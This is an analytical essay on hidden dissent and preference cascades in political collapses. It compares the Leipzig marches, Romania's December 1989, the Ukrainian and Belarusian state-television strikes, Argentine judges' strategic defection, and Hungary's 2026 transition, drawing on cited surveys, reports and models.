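The turnout figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Nearly every account puts the crowd on 9 October at 70,000. *70,000 East Germans Rally for Democracy* (The Harvard Crimson, 1989) reports that the pastor Christoph Wonneberger told reporters that night it was "at least" that many. In *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹* (2012), the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp traces the number to four activists in a church office whom journalists were pressing for a figure. One suggested 50,000 and another 90,000, so they settled in between. They made similar estimates every Monday, and one of them recalled a contact in Berlin telling them that there must be more people than the week before. For a better estimate, Opp and a colleague measured the area the crowd filled in photographs, 41,500 square metres, and multiplied it by three or four people per square metre to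 get between 124,500 and 166,000.

If Opp is right, the police faced roughly two and a half to three times the number they had planned for, which makes their retreat easier to understand. The later figures are a bigger problem, because if the activists raised their estimate each week because someone expected a rise, the series would look like a cascade even if the crowds were not growing. The parliamentary research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2014), gives 500,000 for a Leipzig rally on 11 November, which was a Saturday rather than the usual Monday, in a city of about 530,000 inhabitants.

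Invented figures could still have influenced people, because someone in another town who heard "70,000" on West German television would have reacted to that number whether or not it was right. But researchers who test a theory of turnout against these figures may partly be testing it against the activists' idea of how a growing movement should look.

### Asking people a year later

Opp first doubted the figure of 70,000 because of a survey. In late 1990, he and his colleagues questioned a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents, along with 209 members of opposition groups. Of the 1,225 residents who gave a usable answer, 320 (26%) said they had marched on 9 October. Even if all 70,000 marchers had lived in Leipzig, they would have been at most 16% of the city's population aged 15 and over.

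People who stayed at home during a successful revolution may later claim to have joined it. Opp's team had respondents answer these questions on paper and seal the form in an envelope. They also asked about past membership of the ruling party, which by then was embarrassing, and the total matched the party's records. This suggests that respondents answered that question honestly, although someone who admits past membership might still exaggerate their courage. The photographs are stronger evidence because they don't depend on memory.

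In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern use the survey to argue that leaders played almost no part in the protests. In their account, large numbers of people who shared a grievance, more often political than economic, decided to protest at about the same time and brought along friends and relatives. Opposition groups did little to mobilize them. Dale accepts this for early October and adds further evidence. The leading figures in Leipzig's new opposition groups met on 24 September and arranged their next meeting for 22 October, by which time Honecker had fallen. One opposition leader in Berlin urged people to stay away from demonstrations.

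But Dale objects to calling the marches unorganised. People could gather without being called because activists had spent years establishing Monday evening at St Nicholas as a regular time and place to meet. By the autumn, a Stasi general complained, nobody needed to organise the prayers any longer. Kuran's chain of thresholds needs someone to dissent openly first, and a few people in Leipzig had been doing so since the early 1980s, with hardly anyone following. This suggests that having a few open dissenters matters less than whether others know where and when to find them.

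Opp argues that people marched because they overestimated their own influence. Lohmann replied that people can have reason to march without making this mistake, and gave an example with ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to bring down the government. Success is worth 1 to each person, and each has a private cost of taking part, drawn at random between 0 and 1. People revolt if their cost is below the chance that their own participation will decide the outcome. There are three stable patterns, which differ only in what people expect of one another. In the first, nobody ever revolts. In the second, each person revolts with a probability of 3.6%, and the revolt succeeds about once in 200 attempts. In the third, each person revolts with a probability of 28%, and the revolt succeeds 57% of the time.

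Lohmann also objected that respondents in late 1990 already knew the protests had worked. That knowledge very likely affected their answers when they were asked whether they had thought their participation would make a difference. Opp answered that we still learn more about the protesters' actual attitudes from surveys than from a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. Lohmann's argument is stronger on what people believed beforehand, but the survey is still good evidence of whether they marched, which is much easier to remember.

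### How many, how bad, or how dangerous

Kuran and Lohmann differ on what East Germans learned from seeing the crowds of protesters. In Kuran's account, a woman who already detests the government sees that others oppose it too, so joining them becomes less risky. In Lohmann's, a man who thought his own bad treatment was bad luck sees that thousands of others have been treated badly too, and changes his mind about the government. A secret ballot the day before would have recorded the woman's opposition but not the man's, because he had not yet turned against the government.

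Leipzig offers some evidence for both Kuran's theory and Lohmann's. The institute's finding of growing alienation before 1989 fits Kuran's, because it shows that many young people turned against the system without a march to prompt them. The shift towards marchers who intended to stay in East Germany fits Lohmann's. Neither theory gives much attention to the most obvious lesson of 9 October, that the police would let people march. Wonneberger told reporters that the police's restraint surprised him. In Kuran's model, this restraint could count as a lower penalty for dissent. Lohmann acknowledges in a footnote that a more complex model would let people judge how repressive a government is from how its police treat them.

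Under both theories, a fall in the danger would have brought more people out, so the growth in turnout after 9 October is poor evidence for one over the other. The earlier growth is better evidence because visible repression in Leipzig was getting worse at the time, unlike in Kuran's French and Iranian cases. Crowds grew from about 1,200 to 20,000 and then to 70,000 or more, while the authorities went from tearing down banners to using dogs and threatening to shoot.

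### Moscow, Hungary and the worn-down state

Perhaps East Germans didn't need to learn anything about one another before they protested, because the threat of Soviet force that had kept them quiet was gone. Soviet troops had rescued the East German government in 1953. By the summer of 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made it fairly clear that they would not do so again, and had let Poland's communists give up their monopoly on power. Lohmann herself cites work by Carsten Johnson finding that Gorbachev's reforms made protest less risky.

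This explains a good deal about why 1989 turned out differently from 1953, but less about why the government fell that October. Moscow's change of policy meant Honecker could no longer rely on Soviet troops as a last resort, but he still had his own police, Stasi and army. People in Leipzig didn't feel safe on 9 October, and the historian Franka Maubach argues in *Unwahrscheinliches Glück* that nobody could have counted on the leadership to hold back. The loss of Soviet support may have affected officials more than the crowd, since a police chief who knew that no Soviet tanks were coming had to consider what would happen if his 8,000 men lost.

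Emigration is a harder case for Lohmann's and Kuran's accounts, because it allowed people to act on their discontent without persuading anyone else. Tens of thousands left that summer and autumn, many through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria. The economist Albert Hirschman examined the relation between leaving and protesting in *Exit, voice and the fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). Departures remove some of the people most likely to protest first, which should slow a cascade. But leaving was also visible and risky. In one survey of people who had left between August and November 1989, 35% of those looking for work hadn't found any, and 19% were considering going back. East Germans who saw a neighbour take that risk could draw conclusions about the government and about how many others disliked it. Lohmann concludes that leaving and protesting reinforced each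 other.

Kopstein, in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, objects that all these accounts begin too late. Small, mostly unpolitical acts of resistance by workers had been wearing down the state for decades, and the marches came near the end of that decline. If so, much of the dissent wasn't hidden, because people had been expressing it at work in ways the government could see but not stop. This may explain why the state was weak by 1989, but it doesn't by itself explain why the end took five weeks.

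For the East German public, the polls of young people partly rebut the charge that theorists infer hidden dissent only after a government has fallen. Surveys from the revolution itself are less useful. Karl-Marx-Universität Leipzig's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig on 13. Nov. 1989* records a survey taken at a march four days after the Wall opened, when people could speak their minds much more safely. The charge is stronger for officials, judges and journalists. The best evidence that some of them had reservations is the militia's attendance, but attendance measures willingness to turn up, so we can only guess at opposition from it.

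### Romania in December

Romania is a test of the Soviet explanation because it had no Soviet troops and its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had built his position on defying Moscow. His government still fell within a week. Hall (2000), in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*, finds that events there support several theories, including the idea that people act on what they expect others to do, but do not confirm any one of them alone.

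Ceaușescu's party was best placed to remove him, but it re-elected him unanimously in late November, about two weeks after Bulgaria's communists had ousted their own leader. Six former senior Romanian officials had published a letter against him that spring, and a few journalists and writers had protested, but hardly anyone followed. A threshold theory can explain this if almost everyone else needed to see more people dissent before joining them. But it could explain the opposite outcome just as easily, so neither outcome tests the theory.

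The revolt in Romania began on 15 December in Timișoara, where a few hundred people tried to prevent the eviction of a Hungarian pastor. Two days later troops and police opened fire, killing almost a hundred people. The government then spread the news by sending officials round the city's factories to blame the trouble on drunks and fascists. Workers who hadn't known how much had happened began forming strike committees. On 21 December Ceaușescu addressed a rally in Bucharest on live television. When hostile chants broke out, the broadcast continued for almost three minutes, and viewers across the country saw him falter.

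Hidden dissent explains least about the Romanian army's behaviour. On 20 December soldiers in Timișoara returned to barracks, and the crowds took this to mean that the army was with them. A major who later joined the revolution said the withdrawal must have been ordered from above. Hall thinks the generals mainly wanted to keep the army from falling apart. In Bucharest other units were still shooting demonstrators on the night of 21 December. The square in front of party headquarters opened on 22 December because a captain moved one armoured vehicle and a colonel removed several others, apparently after hearing that the defence minister was dead. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter from the headquarters roof.

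People in Timișoara may have misread why the soldiers left, but the streets were open to them whatever the reason. Inferring private convictions from a collapse is therefore risky.

Loyal members of the Securitate, Romania's secret police, then tried to reverse the process. They used small armed units, gunfire simulators, false radar signals and a flood of phone calls to seem more numerous than they were. Hall suggests they hoped to frighten soldiers who had deserted Ceaușescu into avoiding a firm commitment to either side. More than 900 of the revolution's roughly 1,100 deaths occurred in this phase. The attacks fell sharply after television showed the bodies of Ceaușescu and his wife, whom the new leaders had executed on Christmas Day.

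## State television in Ukraine, 2004, and Belarus, 2020

East German journalists and judges mostly followed events in 1989, and there is little record of what they thought beforehand. Ukraine's television journalists are a better test because some of them told researchers their private views two years before they rebelled. In November 2004, the main channels stopped following the government's instructions within a few days. When a similar number of staff walked out of Belarusian state television in August 2020, the government kept it on the air without them.

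### Instructions for the evening news

Under President Leonid Kuchma, Ukrainian stations received temnyky, unsigned memos that set out which events to cover, how to interpret them and which to ignore. According to Human Rights Watch's *Informal State Censorship Through Temniki*, a few stations close to a pro-presidential party began receiving them in autumn 2001. By August 2002, soon after Viktor Medvedchuk became head of the presidential administration, every national station was getting them. A typical memo listed the week's themes, each with an interpretation or a note "for internal use". One included a request to ignore a press conference by the opposition politician Yulia Tymoshenko. In September 2002, a journalist counted about 50,000 people at an anti-Kuchma protest, but editors expected the journalist to report 15,000.

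Medvedchuk also controlled the state channel UT-1 and the two largest private channels, Inter and 1+1, which together had about 60% of the audience, according to *Revolution in the News*, a report for the International Federation of Journalists (Crouch, 2005). Viktor Pinchuk, Kuchma's son-in-law, controlled three more. A viewer who doubted a story on one of these six channels and switched to another would usually find the same story, so the additional channels gave little more protection.

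Stations that disobeyed risked tax inspections or trouble with their licences. Managers seldom sacked anyone, partly because a dismissal would have confirmed that censorship existed. Journalists received most of their pay off the books, so managers could punish them quietly by stopping those payments while keeping them on the staff.

Human Rights Watch's 2003 report *The Impact of Temniki on Freedom of Expression* records what some of these people thought. One editor-in-chief told his journalists, "I am the worst. I am suppressing freedom of speech." When one correspondent's editors banned pictures of the opposition leader Viktor Yushchenko at a protest, the correspondent mentioned him in the commentary instead. Others saw no point in resigning because every channel was the same. More than 300 journalists had signed a manifesto against censorship, but very few worked in television news.

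The people who spoke to Human Rights Watch may not have been typical, since contented journalists had less reason to talk. But they spoke while Kuchma was in power, so they weren't adjusting their memories to suit a new government. At some stations, journalists were open with one another about their views. One editor said that everyone in his circle understood why their chief complied. Journalists at these stations already knew that colleagues objected, but not which of them would act. At another station, people were too afraid for their jobs to discuss censorship.

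### From 42 signatures to a strike

The 2004 presidential election set Yushchenko against the prime minister, Viktor Yanukovych, whom Kuchma had chosen as his successor. In October a court case froze the bank accounts of Channel 5, a small station that ignored the temnyky and belonged to an ally of Yushchenko. Its staff began a hunger strike on 25 October. Three days later, 42 journalists from five other stations publicly refused to keep producing one-sided news.

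Within two days, 180 journalists from 18 channels had signed their statement, and by mid-November more than 300 had. A similar statement in 2002 had about 400 signatures, but Crouch considers that one more of a gesture, because the 2004 one committed signatories to refusing work. Yegor Sobolev, an organiser for the journalists' union behind the protest, thought it mattered that people were now accusing their managers in public instead of arguing with them in private.

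At first the protest achieved little. News coverage improved slightly and then slipped back. Seven journalists at 1+1 resigned on 29 October because they felt their colleagues weren't supporting them, and UT-1 declined to renew one signatory's contract. If nothing else had happened, the protest might have ended there, as in Kuran's example of a ten-person society in which a second person joins the first and nobody follows.

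The run-off on 21 November, which observers and the opposition considered fraudulent, brought hundreds of thousands of protesters into central Kyiv. On election day and the day after, four newsreaders at 1+1 refused to present the coverage, and the channel had to drop some bulletins. On 24 November, the day the election commission declared Yanukovych the winner, 14 news journalists at UT-1 went on strike. They stayed in the building to argue with their colleagues, and by the next morning 330 people had signed up, according to Crouch. Reporters Without Borders (2005) counts 237 staff on strike from 25 November. Its figure may be lower because some people signed without stopping work.

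The best-known act of the revolt came from Nataliya Dmytruk, who interpreted UT-1's news into sign language. She told deaf viewers not to believe the official results and apologised for having translated lies. Crouch and Reporters Without Borders date this to 25 November, while CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2004* places it only "soon after" the vote. Dmytruk said afterwards that she had thought about it for a long time and expected to lose her job. Her colleagues hadn't known what she was planning, but they gathered round to support her and asked management for more freedom.

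Crouch's chronology puts the start of the strike a day before she went on air at eleven o'clock, although her own account makes it sound as if she set off the revolt. She took a serious risk, but hundreds of colleagues had already taken one.

That afternoon, representatives of every editorial department at UT-1 told management that they would all walk out unless they could report what was happening. The channel broadcast its first uncensored bulletin at nine that evening. Olga Kashpor, one of the original 14, told Crouch, "Yesterday I was very scared. Today we are all very happy." At Inter, a presenter had walked out during an advertising break after managers made him keep interviewing Yanukovych's supporters for hours. His colleagues then demanded a meeting with the editor, and Inter also broadcast balanced news that Thursday. Staff at 1+1 opened their bulletin by apologizing for their earlier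 work.

### Officers, diplomats and judges

Part of the security service, the SBU, was working against Yanukovych by then. In *How Top Spies in Ukraine Changed the Nation's Path*, Chivers (2005) reports that the agency's chief, Ihor Smeshko, had assigned a general as a secret contact with Yushchenko's team that summer. On 22 November the SBU publicly contradicted a prosecutor who had said the agency was ready to put down lawlessness. Two days later a news website published transcripts of Yanukovych's campaign staff discussing how to pad the vote. Yushchenko's chief of staff, Oleh Rybachuk, said he had received them from the SBU, which had bugged the campaign.

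On the night of 28 November, more than 10,000 interior troops prepared to leave for Kyiv, 3,000 of them with guns. SBU and military intelligence officers telephoned the troops' commanders to warn them that the army and the SBU would defend the protesters. The opposition also alerted the American ambassador, John Herbst, who rang Pinchuk. Pinchuk rang Medvedchuk, and Medvedchuk rang the interior minister, who said he knew nothing about the order. The troops turned back. Their commander later claimed that he had been bluffing, so it is uncertain whether the calls prevented an attack.

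On 3 December the Supreme Court annulled the result. PBS News Hour's *Ukrainian Supreme Court Invalidates Election* (2004) reported that the 18-judge panel ordered a new run-off for 26 December and that its ruling could not be appealed. Yushchenko won the repeat vote.

| Date | Television | Security services | Courts and officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–22 November | Newsreaders at 1+1 refuse to present | SBU contradicts the prosecutor | |
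| 24 November | 14 journalists strike at UT-1 | Transcripts of vote-rigging talks appear online | Election commission declares Yanukovych the winner |
| 25 November | UT-1, Inter and 1+1 broadcast balanced news | Five officers address the crowd | Supreme Court has just agreed to hear complaints |
| 28 November | | Officers warn the interior troops to stop | Kuchma's security council votes for a peaceful solution |
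| 3 December | | | Supreme Court annuls the result |

### Whether the checks moved one another

People in television clearly influenced one another. The UT-1 strikers won over colleagues face to face, and Crouch describes protests at other channels as inspired partly by UT-1 and partly by the street demonstrations. But the newsreaders at 1+1 had refused to work before the UT-1 strike began, so that strike can't have set off all the protests.

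The evidence that dissent spread between institutions is thinner. On 25 November five SBU officers, some retired or in the reserve, read a statement to the crowd. They urged the Supreme Court to judge the complaints objectively and asked police and soldiers to remember that they served the people. The next morning cadets from the Interior Ministry's academy joined the protest. The cadets may have been responding to the officers, but they could also see the crowds. Two of the officers on the stage told Chivers that their wives had been in the square.

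The judges may have taken courage from the officers and the new television coverage, or they may have ruled as they did because of the evidence of fraud. Research on other courts makes the first explanation plausible. In *Judges and Their Allies*, Trochev and Ellett (2014) argue that judges in partly authoritarian countries resist interference more successfully when they have strong allies outside the courts. Uganda's judges grumbled among themselves when paramilitaries stormed Kampala's courthouse in 2005, but they went on strike with lawyers after the same kind of interference two years later.

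In Ukraine it is hard to tell how much the checks influenced one another and how much the crowds influenced them all, because everything happened within two weeks while protesters filled the capital. If the crowds were the main cause, the checks were still correlated while they recovered. This helped Ukraine, since journalists, officers and judges all turned at about the same time. But a government that could clear the streets might then face no resistance from any of them.

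### Conviction or a bet on the winner

Journalists, owners and officials may have changed sides because they expected Kuchma's camp to lose, regardless of their private views, but the timing is evidence against this for those who moved first. The 42 journalists signed before the first round, in which each main candidate won about 40%, and several soon suffered for signing. The 14 at UT-1 went on strike the day the commission declared the government's candidate the winner, although they had already seen the crowds.

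Either motive could explain why hundreds joined them overnight. Sobolev said that the "hesitant majority" had moved unexpectedly, and some of them may have waited until the outcome looked clearer. The managers and owners are easier to judge, because their staff wouldn't have needed to strike if they had abandoned Yanukovych first. Managers at both channels gave way after pressure from below, at UT-1 after an ultimatum and at 1+1 after presenters had stopped work. Some of them may have been relieved, given what editors had said in 2002.

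Rybachuk told Chivers that the SBU officers had risked their lives and careers, but Tymoshenko thought that many of them, including Smeshko, were protecting themselves in case Yushchenko won. Secret contacts before an election are consistent with both views. Smeshko reportedly tried to resign about a week before the run-off and vowed never to work for Yanukovych, which looks more like conviction. But Chivers interviewed the officers after Yushchenko had won, when they had good reason to present themselves as his early supporters. Many other officials never changed sides. *Ukraine's Orange Revolution* cites an election-monitoring group's estimate that 85,000 local officials had helped with the fraud.

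Journalists in Donetsk, Yanukovych's home region in the east, were much less likely to receive temnyky, yet their coverage was just as one-sided and very few of them protested. Crouch reports that after the tycoon Rinat Akhmetov bought the successful newspaper *Salon*, its professional journalists left and inexperienced staff replaced them. When someone murdered a local television journalist in 2001, some of his colleagues said he deserved it. Fear may still have played a part, but these newsrooms seem to have had less hidden dissent than those in Kyiv, and the same election and protests brought out little of it.

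The change in Kyiv outlasted the strike. Before the repeat vote, the election-monitoring mission OSCE/ODIHR (2004) found that the main media were covering the campaign in a balanced way. But a union organiser warned Crouch that low wages, cash payments for favourable stories and secretive ownership remained, and that journalists could easily lose their gains. KHPG's *State TV and radio channels once again receiving instructions on content* (2012) reported that a leaked letter from the state broadcasting committee suggested the government was issuing instructions again. In Ukraine, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, new governments also pressured and weakened the judiciary after benefiting from its election rulings, according to *Fragmentation?* (2013).

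### The walkout in Minsk

Alexander Lukashenko, who had ruled Belarus since 1994, claimed a landslide in the election of 9 August 2020. Police used rubber bullets, stun grenades and clubs against the protests that followed and arrested nearly 7,000 people, according to *Strike at Belarus' state TV erodes government control* (Karmanau, 2020). At least three protesters died. An estimated 200,000 people still rallied in Minsk on 16 August.

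The next day staff at the state broadcaster, Belteleradio, stopped work. They wanted a new election, the release of political prisoners and an end to censorship. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that about 100 people gathered on the first day and that some 55 of the company's 1,500 employees had signed a petition. The main channel showed repeats for at least two hours. By the end of the month, estimates had reached about 300 strikers and 100 resignations, according to The Moscow Times' *Belarus TV Staffs Up With Kremlin-Funded Journalists* (2020).

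That made the strike about as large as the one at UT-1, with roughly a fifth of the workforce taking part. Factory workers, medical staff and actors also walked out that week, and journalists at the state newspaper *Zvyazda* demanded an end to censorship.

Belteleradio's chairman, Ivan Eismont, urged staff who disagreed with him to resign instead of striking. Kuchma had told the Ukrainian signatories much the same in 2004, but managers in Minsk acted on it at once. By 19 August they had locked the strikers out, and police were checking passes at four points around the building, according to the Institute of Mass Information's *Employees of Belarusian state television replaces with RT staff*. Inside, colleagues were showing Russian directors, camera operators and technicians how the equipment worked. The UT-1 strikers had gained most of their support by staying inside and arguing, which the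 Minsk strikers could no longer do.

### Six or nine people, just in case

On 21 August Lukashenko said that he had asked Russia for two or three groups of television journalists, six or nine people, "just in case". He added that half the strikers had already returned and that he would not take back anyone who left from then on. In Belsat's *The time for compromise is past*, strikers confirmed that many people had gone back to work after management called them in, one group at a time, to pressure them.

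Two employees said that at least two teams from RT, the Kremlin-funded broadcaster, had arrived since 18 August, but RT's editor-in-chief denied that any of its staff were working for Belarusian television. The people Belsat interviewed had heard of Russian technicians and could name one RT journalist, a former colleague who was back on air. Reporters Without Borders' *Belarus media purge now reaching into propaganda apparatus* later reported that RT staff had filled the gaps. Belteleradio also hired very young Belarusians.

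Six or nine newcomers could not do the work of 300 people, but a few who could run the equipment were enough to reduce the damage from the walkout. A striker whom Belsat calls Hanna thought that management could replace writers fairly easily, but that losing technicians would really hurt, and nearly all the news division's video and lighting engineers had walked out. Hanna also thought that the newcomers' presence warned those who had stayed that nobody was irreplaceable.

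Another employee, who had protested outside with a placard, told Belsat that many people still going to work sympathised with the strikers, and that some of them were single parents, had large loans or were being treated for serious illnesses. Their sympathy did not appear in the broadcasts. A director who had joined the protest told DW that the coverage became more radical after the Russians arrived and even more hostile to peaceful protesters. Replacing the dissenters had therefore left viewers worse informed than before the strike.

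At *Zvyazda* the authorities replaced the editor on 20 August, and a journalist there told CPJ that the paper had become a propaganda outlet.

### Why it stopped there

Replacement and policing were probably two of several reasons the walkout failed to spread. The police continued to break up protests and detain people, and having friends in the force gave little protection. Vyacheslau Lamanosau, a Belteleradio director who made programmes about the police and knew the interior minister, told Belsat that officers had beaten him and held him for 22 hours after finding photographs of demonstrations on his phone. In Ukraine, by contrast, senior officers had warned the interior troops that other armed men might oppose them.

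No Belarusian court annulled the election, and courts later punished people who had left state television. In May 2023 a court sentenced Olga Gladka, a former manager, to three years of house arrest, although she had moved to another line of work just before the protests began. Reporters Without Borders (2025) has documented 589 arbitrary arrests of independent media staff in Belarus, and at least 43 of those arrested were still in custody in January 2025.

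Ukraine's journalists also had practical advantages. Their union had two years' experience of protesting against censorship, and Channel 5 was already showing the crowds live. They worked for several companies, so strikers at one could hope to influence the others, while Belteleradio had a single owner. Lukashenko could also ask Moscow for staff. Crushing the protests left him weaker and more dependent on the Kremlin than ever, according to Taipei Times (2026), but he stayed in power.

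Fear of the police doesn't fully explain why the strike at Belteleradio failed, since staff went on strike after the worst of the street violence. Many strikers gave up in the days when managers locked them out and brought in substitutes. Events moved too quickly to separate the effects of the lockout and the substitutes, but both made it harder for the strikers to win over the staff who had stayed.

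### What replacement does to a cascade

Kuran's society of ten people shows why replacing a few people can be enough to stop opposition from spreading. In one version, the thresholds are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 80, with one loyalist at 100, and open opposition reaches 90% if the ruler does nothing. The first person dissents on Monday, and the second sees 10% opposition and joins on Tuesday. That night the ruler replaces the first person with a loyalist. On Wednesday the third person, who needs to see 20%, sees only 10% and keeps quiet. The ruler then replaces the second person too, and open opposition falls to zero.

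The ruler has removed the two people who needed the least encouragement to dissent. Seven people who would dissent if enough others did are still there, but the boldest of them needs to see two others dissent first. If that person dissented anyway, the next would need to see three dissenters and would see only one. However many of the seven dissented together, starting with the boldest, the next person would still need to see two more.

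This assumes that people stop counting colleagues who have lost their jobs. In Minsk, some of the dismissed staff were protesting just outside. Those still working could see that the protesters had not changed their minds, but also that the programmes were being broadcast without them.

Hidden dissent makes agreement reversible only if dissenters can stay in their jobs long enough to obstruct something. A judge or journalist whom the government can replace within days is no longer a check, however sincere their objection. The outcome depends on how fast people join the dissent compared with how fast the ruler can find substitutes, such as Russian technicians or AI systems. At UT-1, more than 300 people joined the original 14 within a day, and management had no comparable supply of replacements. Supreme court judges are even harder to replace at short notice. Kuchma had no other 18 judges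 who could lawfully have heard the case, and dismissing the judges after they ruled would not have restored Yanukovych's victory.

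## Judges who turned and loyalists who stayed: Argentina and Hungary

Incoming governments in Argentina regularly replaced the Supreme Court, which Kuchma could not do in Ukraine. Argentine justices formally hold their posts for life, but in the decades after Juan Perón they served 5.6 years on average, compared with 16.3 years for American justices. The military replaced the whole court after its coup in 1976, and Raúl Alfonsín replaced it again when democracy returned in 1983. In 1990 Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, gained control of the court by enlarging it from five seats to nine and appointing six of the justices.

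The political scientist Gretchen Helmke (2002) found in *The Logic of Strategic Defection* that such insecure judges obeyed the government mainly while it looked likely to last.

### Ruling for the next government

In Helmke's account, the main danger to an insecure judge comes from the next government, since the current one chose the judge. If the opposition takes over, it has reason to punish judges who upheld policies it hated. Helmke therefore expects judges to start ruling against a government once it begins to lose power, especially in the cases its opponents care about most. Helmke calls this strategic defection. Judges who believe the government will fall have reason to defect even if they don't sincerely disagree with it.

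Suppose a judge loses 10 units if punished by either side and gains 2 by ruling as they sincerely believe. A judge with no view of the case starts ruling against the government once its chance of survival drops below 50%. One who privately thinks the government is wrong turns below 60%, and one who thinks it is right turns below 40%. If a scandal cuts that chance from 90% to 30% within a month, all three turn. The public sees a court that had obeyed for years suddenly annulling decrees, just as it would in a preference cascade. But one of these judges still agrees with the government, and none of them had to see another dissent first, because they were all reacting to the same news.

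Judges of this kind can't start a government's collapse, because they wait for voters, strikers or rival officers to weaken it first. If it recovered, they would go back to obeying it. They also follow the likely winner, whatever that side stands for, so a court that deserts a failing dictatorship might also desert an elected government that expects a coup.

### Twenty years of votes

Helmke collected 7,562 votes that individual justices cast in 932 cases between 1976 and 1995. The government has no stake in many of the thousands of cases the court decides each year, so Helmke used only those in which the state was a party or that concerned a decree by the sitting executive. Each case also had to have a full opinion, because justices do not sign summary ones. Helmke coded each vote as for or against the government, based in the few mixed decisions on which side had won on the merits.

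Helmke treated about the last two years of each government as its final period. By 1981 the military faced mass protests over human rights, a failing economy and a coup within its own leadership, and Argentine law journals were debating what would happen to the regime's judges. Alfonsín's party lost seats in the 1987 midterm elections, and his approval rating fell from 42% that April to 9% before the 1989 election. Menem is the comparison case because he grew more popular and won a second term in 1995.

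| Government | Votes against it earlier | Votes against it in its last two years | Votes against its decrees in the year before that | Votes against its decrees in its last two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military, 1976–83 | 36% (to 1980) | 48%, then 46% | 24% | 48%, then 51% |
| Alfonsín, 1983–89 | About 37% (to 1987) | 47% on average | 25% | 35%, then 67% |
| Menem's first term, 1989–95 | 40% (1993) | About 25% | 37% | 30%, then 25% |

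Even a secure government lost more than a third of these votes, but many of them concerned matters such as taxes and customs. The justices were more careful in cases about the ruler's own decrees, where all 16 votes they cast in 1977 and 1978 were for the military.

Four of the twelve justices who served on the military's five-seat court sat both before and during the decline, and Helmke estimates that they became 41 percentage points more likely to vote against a decree, so new appointees alone don't explain the change. The military had not begun to behave worse, either. Since the coup, the justices had been receiving petitions of habeas corpus, which ask a court to examine whether a detention is lawful, on behalf of detained and "disappeared" people. In 1981 all 11 votes in such cases favored the government, while in 1982, 69% of 39 votes went against it. With five justices to a case, though,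 those 39 votes probably came from only about eight cases.

The evidence from Alfonsín's presidency is weaker. When Helmke controlled for each type of case separately, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. It reappeared, at six percentage points, only when she combined the types in which justices most often ruled against the government into one category.

### Conviction or calculation

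These votes show when the justices turned but not what they had thought beforehand, and Helmke had no independent measure of their views. Hidden dissent could have produced much of the same pattern. A judge who was horrified by the disappearances in 1976 but too frightened to say so might also have begun freeing prisoners in 1982.

The prisoners mattered both to troubled judges and to the democrats about to take power, so the cases in which the justices turned against the government don't settle the matter. A better test would use cases in which the next government wanted one ruling and the legal profession thought another was correct. Helmke suggests this kind of research to distinguish judges who care about their legal reputation from those who fear punishment.

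Although the military's troubles were visible in 1981, votes against its decrees rose only from 17% in 1980 to 24% in 1981, then doubled in 1982. Most justices therefore turned after power had visibly begun to shift. We would expect this from judges with no objection of their own, but a judge who did object would wait almost as long if frightened enough. If the punishment in the example above were 100 units instead of 10, the judge who thinks the government is wrong would not rule against it until its chance of survival fell to 51%. It is similarly hard to tell whether the Ukrainian judges who annulled the 2004 election had objected all along, since huge crowds were already in the streets when they ruled.

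A few votes look more like conviction than calculation. All four habeas corpus votes in 1979 went against the military while its hold on power was still firm. In 1986, 58% of votes on decrees went against Alfonsín, a year before the midterm defeat that Helmke treats as the earliest sign of his decline. Strategic defection doesn't explain either result. But each government had chosen most of the justices who later ruled on its decrees, so few of them are likely to have been committed opponents from the start, and calculation probably accounts for much of the change in their votes.

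Turning against the military government did not save its justices' seats, because Alfonsín replaced them all. They may still have turned out of self-interest, since a judge who is unsure what the next government will do has little to lose by trying to please it. A self-interested judge's ruling can still free a prisoner, but the same judge would have left that prisoner in jail a few years earlier, when the government was secure.

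### Eight resignations that did not come

Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, appointed people it trusted to long terms in posts meant to check the government. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) describes a system Fidesz designed to outlast its time in office. Péter Polt, a party member in the 1990s, headed the prosecution service for 21 years. In May 2025, a few months before he turned 70 and became too old for election, parliament elected him to a twelve-year term on the Constitutional Court, according to Portfolio's *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (2025). Parliament made him the court's president the following month.

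On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won Hungary's general election and ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power. Tisza took 141 of 199 seats, more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution, on a record turnout of 79.56%, according to Veridica's *Absolute cinema*. Voters could remove Orbán without a cascade because, in a secret ballot, nobody has to wait for others to dissent first.

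That night Magyar called on eight office-holders to resign by 31 May. They included Polt, President Tamás Sulyok, the president of the Supreme Court, the prosecutor general and the head of the Media Council. None of the eight had left office when the deadline passed, according to *The removal of high public office holders* (2026), by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group. In June, Szelényi wrote in *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026) that many other senior officials were still loyal to Orbán and that Magyar planned to replace large numbers of them.

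Sulyok did adapt in one respect. He said that he meant to support Tisza's programme and that a president had a duty to sign what had to be signed. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the philosopher János Kis considered this another reason to remove him, because a president who would sign anything for either government had shown that he lacked the integrity to check one.

In Hungary's public media, the change came from above. By early August the government had dismissed the heads of the state media, as well as the president and the prosecutor general, according to Euronews' *Tartósnak épült, hónapok alatt omlott össze* (2026). At Ukraine's UT-1, by contrast, journalists had forced their managers to change the news. We can't infer from the dismissals what Hungary's state media journalists believed, and some may have been glad to see their bosses go.

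### Seven judges withdraw

The clearest break within the old institutions came at the Constitutional Court. Magyar was threatening to have the constitution amended to settle Sulyok's case, and on 11 June Sulyok asked the court to rule on whether parliament could amend it to settle an individual case. Polt scheduled an extraordinary hearing for 22 June. Daily News Hungary reported that seven of the 15 judges then withdrew from the case, leaving eight when the court needed ten. Polt cancelled the hearing, although a draft opinion in Sulyok's favour reportedly already existed.

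The judges who withdrew had respectable legal reasons. According to bne IntelliNews, a majority of the court reportedly thought the petition inadmissible or outside its powers, and several objected to ruling on an amendment that did not yet exist. They also had a conflict of interest, since such an amendment might end their terms, but so did the eight who did not withdraw.

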